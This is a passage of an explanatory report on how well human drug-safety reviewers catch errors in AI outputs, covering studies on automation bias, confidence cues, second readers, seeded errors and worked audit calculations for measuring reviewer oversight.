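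Other studies in the field have measured different outcomes. *Trust but Verify* measured FDA safety reviewers' acceptance of a duplicate-detection tool, and most said they were likely to use it and had medium to high confidence in it. *Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist*, a crossover study in Bayer's drug-safety department, examined how efficiently staff could document cases. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* comes closer to measuring reviewer error. The study randomised the order in which 17 research coordinators and nurses searched cancer patients' notes for side effects with and without AI help. That design can show whether the tool helps on balance, but measuring how often people follow it when it is wrong would require planted errors.

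Wrong outputs will probably mislead some drug-safety reviewers, since they misled students, radiologists, pharmacists and physicians. The percentages from those studies are much less likely to apply to them. In the 2025 ChatGPT trial, half of the recommendations given to one group were wrong, whereas a drug-safety reviewer might see one error in 200 outputs and be less alert to it. The reviewer also can't examine the patient and may wait weeks for a missing laboratory result. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, reports that people defer to software more when its output is hard to verify. Lyell and colleagues found that complexity had no such effect, though their students could always get the answer with one click.

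Drug-safety reviewers have some advantages. They use the same system every day and can learn where it fails, and many of their decisions go through a later medical review. A department could test its own staff by giving them a few hundred old reports whose correct handling is known, some with correct system outputs and others with wrong ones.

### Judging first, explanations and confidence scores

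Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers judge better when they record their view before seeing the system's output, a step meant to keep the output from influencing that view. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Yin and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed more accurately when they saw the AI's advice only after making their own diagnosis. They also cite one by Fogliato and colleagues in which veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's findings from the start. The radiologists who judged first rarely changed their minds afterwards, even when the AI could have helped them.

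*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, which found that clinicians did better when they considered AI output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. This is only indirect evidence against having reviewers judge a case before they see the software's output, because judging first isn't quite the same as a handover. Judging first also takes time, and a reviewer who expects the software to correct her may record a careless first view. It makes most sense for new drug-event pairs and ambiguous causality cases, where a wrong output is hard to spot. A department should also require it for a small random sample of other cases, because that is the only way to learn what reviewers would have decided without the software.

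Explanations have a weaker record. Clinicians interviewed by Hassan and colleagues (also cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*) considered explanations essential when they disagreed with an AI system. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong outputs. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models helped less-experienced physicians, but biased suggestions removed much of the benefit, and showing the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

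Extra information also takes effort to process. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, tracked the eye movements of 30 pharmacists doing the bottle-checking task. When AI help was available, 19% to 26% of their fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) were on the AI's part of the screen, but they looked at the photograph of the filled bottle as often as they did without the help. Pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty spent longer looking at the original images, which the researchers interpret as longer cognitive processing. This could mean more careful checking as well as more mental load. Lester and colleagues, however, found that pharmacists with the confidence chart decided faster in most situations, so it is unclear whether the chart slows checking.

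For a case report, the most useful explanation is probably a link to the sentence the output depends on. The reviewer can check in a few seconds whether the letter says "admitted to hospital", while a paragraph defending the classification gives her more text to assess and may be as wrong as the classification itself.

Some randomised evidence supports confidence scores. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 physicians and six invented patients, again with errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers derived the case ratings by averaging ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning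 than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

That rating combined three models, so it differs from a single model's score for its own output. A traffic light based on the GSK translation model's own certainty would have tended to direct reviewers to the wrong cases. Even with a reliable score, a department should check whether red lights lead reviewers to reject correct outputs.

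### Second readers, training and seeded errors

When each reader catches half of the errors, a second reader halves the number missed only if the two readers' misses are independent. Suppose the software's summaries contain 50 errors, 20 of them omissions that nobody could detect without the original documents. A reader who sees only the summaries catches 25 of the other 30. A second reader with the same summaries and ability would catch about four of the remaining five, bringing the total to 29 instead of the 37 or 38 expected if their misses were independent. Giving the second reader the original documents would do more good than adding a third reader with only the summaries.

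Another AI model can be the second reader, and the traffic-light trial offers some support for this. Its models came from different families, which should make shared mistakes less likely. They can still miss the same problem, particularly if they all receive the same incomplete summary.

Training alone is not enough. All 44 physicians in the 2025 trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. But the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented a larger drop. Training in a system's particular faults might work better than a general warning, because a reviewer who knows that the software misses the admission box on one form can look there.

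Seeded errors, which are outputs known to be wrong and placed among real ones, can measure reviewers' performance as well as improve it. CIOMS suggests injecting simulated false positives in a training environment. A department should also include serious cases that were wrongly cleared, because reviewers who easily spot false alarms may still miss what the software failed to flag. It should also include some surprising outputs known to be correct, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

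A small test gives only a rough estimate of one reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 seeded errors might have a true catch rate from 27% to 73%. If a team catches 50 of 100, the range is 40% to 60%. It is therefore better to combine results across the team, and to use individual results for coaching rather than ranking.

Seeding also changes the conditions it is meant to measure. If the software makes five errors in 1,000 outputs and the department adds 20 more, errors become about five times as common, and reviewers may notice them more easily. Their results on seeded errors would then overstate how many real ones they catch. Spreading the 20 over several months would reduce this effect. Constant seeding might keep reviewers more alert, though none of the trials described here tested that in a drug-safety department.

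The department should tell reviewers that it plants false outputs among those they check, but not which ones are false. Each planted output needs a label hidden from reviewers and an automatic block that keeps it from reaching the safety database or regulators. Staff should test that block before planting any false outputs, because one that a reviewer misses could otherwise be treated as real safety data.

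### A worked audit

Suppose the software produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers override 40 outputs, and an audit finds that 25 of those outputs were wrong and 15 were right.

| | Output wrong | Output right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrides it | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Reviewer accepts it | 25 | 935 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The reviewers catch half of the errors, and 62.5% of their overrides are justified. But they also replace 15 right outputs with wrong ones, so the number of errors falls only from 50 to 40. This assumes that every justified override leads to the right answer. If the reviewers replaced five of the 25 wrong outputs they caught with other wrong answers, 45 errors would remain.

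The override rate is 4%, but that figure alone is almost no help in judging whether the overrides reduced errors. If all 40 overrides had been correct, only 10 errors would remain. If the reviewers had chosen 40 outputs at random, about two of those outputs would have been wrong, and the total number of errors would have risen to about 86. The override rate would be 4% in both cases. Overrides reduce the number of errors only when more than half of the overrides are correct. A manager who sets a target for the rate can increase errors, since the easiest way to reach it is to override more correct outputs.

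The catch rate is also hard to measure, because nobody knows in advance that 25 of the 960 accepted outputs are wrong. Suppose the auditor reads all 40 overrides and a random 240 of the accepted outputs, and finds six errors among the 240. Scaling up gives an estimate of 24 errors among the 960, with a 95% range of about 9 to 51, so the reviewers' true catch rate could be anywhere from a third to nearly three-quarters. An auditor who reads only the overrides can't estimate the catch rate.

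Artificially adding errors to a test set changes some of these measures. CIOMS warns that it inflates precision, the share of highlighted cases that are genuine. It also inflates the share of overrides that are correct. If half of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, and reviewers overrode wrong and correct outputs at the same rates as before, they would correctly override 250 and wrongly override about eight. The share of their overrides that were correct would rise from 62.5% to 97%.

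The worst mistake is to use the reviewers' own decisions as the reference standard. In *Human-in-the-Loop AI-Assisted Full Text Review for Safety Evidence Identification*, Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues had an experienced reviewer accept or reject an AI tool's suggestions on roughly 500 publications about five drugs. The reported accuracy of 97.87% measures how closely the tool and the reviewer agreed, because the reference standard was the reviewer's final decisions, made with the suggestions on screen. If the reviewer had accepted every suggestion without reading anything, the tool's accuracy would have been 100%.

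### Severity and delay

The worked audit counts every error equally. Suppose five of the 50 wrong outputs misclassify serious cases as non-serious, and the other 45 are minor coding errors. The reviewers catch one of the five misclassifications and 24 of the 45 coding errors. Three of their 15 wrong overrides also downgrade serious cases.

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 5 | 7 |
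| Minor errors | 45 | 33 |
| All errors | 50 | 40 |

The review reduces the total number of errors but increases the number that could hurt someone. If a serious error matters more than six times as much as a minor one, the review has done more harm than good. The weight is a judgement, so the department should choose it before the audit and show the unweighted counts beside the result.

Review also delays correct outputs. If 100 of the 1,000 outputs concern serious cases and eight of them wait in the review queue beyond day 15, the audit should report eight late cases alongside the 10 errors that review removed. It should also record when reviewers caught each error. Laux distinguishes overseers who take part in a decision from those who correct it later. Before a later correction, the wrong record may already have reached a regulator or kept a flag from appearing in that month's screening.

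Faster review isn't necessarily better. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, AI assistance cut pharmacists' average review time across 213 prescriptions from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes per prescription. The researchers think this was partly because the software flagged potentially problematic prescriptions and let pharmacists concentrate on them. A department that wants a similar reduction should also measure how many problems reviewers miss among the cases the software didn't flag.

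### Establishing the truth when experts disagree

An audit needs correct answers, but for causality these are often unavailable. Experts in the study mentioned earlier fully agreed on only about 61% of cases. CIOMS recommends using several assessors, preferably ones who don't know which model is being tested, and written guidelines for classifying cases. The guidelines should allow more than one right answer where necessary. For example, two neighbouring MedDRA terms may both fit the same description, and calling one an error would penalise a reasonable choice.

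Panel members shouldn't see the earlier verdicts, and they should vote before any discussion so that a confident colleague doesn't sway the others. The auditor should then report a range that reflects any split votes. Suppose the members unanimously support 17 of the 40 overrides, unanimously reject nine and split on 14. The share of correct overrides then lies between 42.5% and 77.5%. Because that range includes 50%, the auditor can't tell whether the overrides reduced the number of errors, and reporting a single figure of 62.5% would hide this.

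Later information can settle some disputes. A hospital letter may show that the jaundice began before the patient took the drug, or a new study may confirm a suspected reaction. The auditor then needs to judge separately whether the decision was right and whether it was reasonable given the evidence at the time. If a reviewer dismissed a flag after careful work and turns out to be wrong, the department should correct the decision. It should retrain a reviewer who dismissed a flag without reading it, even if the dismissal turns out to be right.

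Old safety signals are particularly hard to use for testing reviewers. CIOMS points out that experts can't be blinded to history, because they already know which drugs turned out to be harmful. An auditor can reduce this problem by using less familiar drugs or recent cases that the reviewers haven't seen, but then has to wait longer to find out whether the drugs were harmful.

### What an auditor should ask for

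*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. This separates automation bias from ordinary error. The software probably misled a reviewer who abandoned a correct first view after seeing a wrong output, but it may not have misled one who had already reached the same wrong conclusion.

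| Ask for | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| First view, output and final decision for a random sample | How often the software corrects reviewers and how often it misleads them |
| All overrides and a random sample of accepted outputs | Catch rate, wrong overrides and net change in errors |
| A random sample of machine-cleared reports | Errors that no reviewer had a chance to catch |
| Results for seeded errors and surprising right outputs | Whether reviewers can tell good outputs from bad |
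| Times of arrival, opening, decision and submission | Late cases, and decisions too quick for anyone to have read the report |
| Results by severity, drug age, language and software version | Weak spots that an average hides |
| The panel's individual votes and the disputed cases | How much the conclusions depend on opinion |

The auditor should also ask how the department handles disagreements between reviewers and the model, which Wu and colleagues say it has to decide explicitly. In some departments, the reviewer's answer always stands. Others retrain the model on every override, which in the worked audit would mean training it on 15 wrong answers out of 40. A department that does this should have someone verify the overrides first, starting with those that downgraded a serious case.
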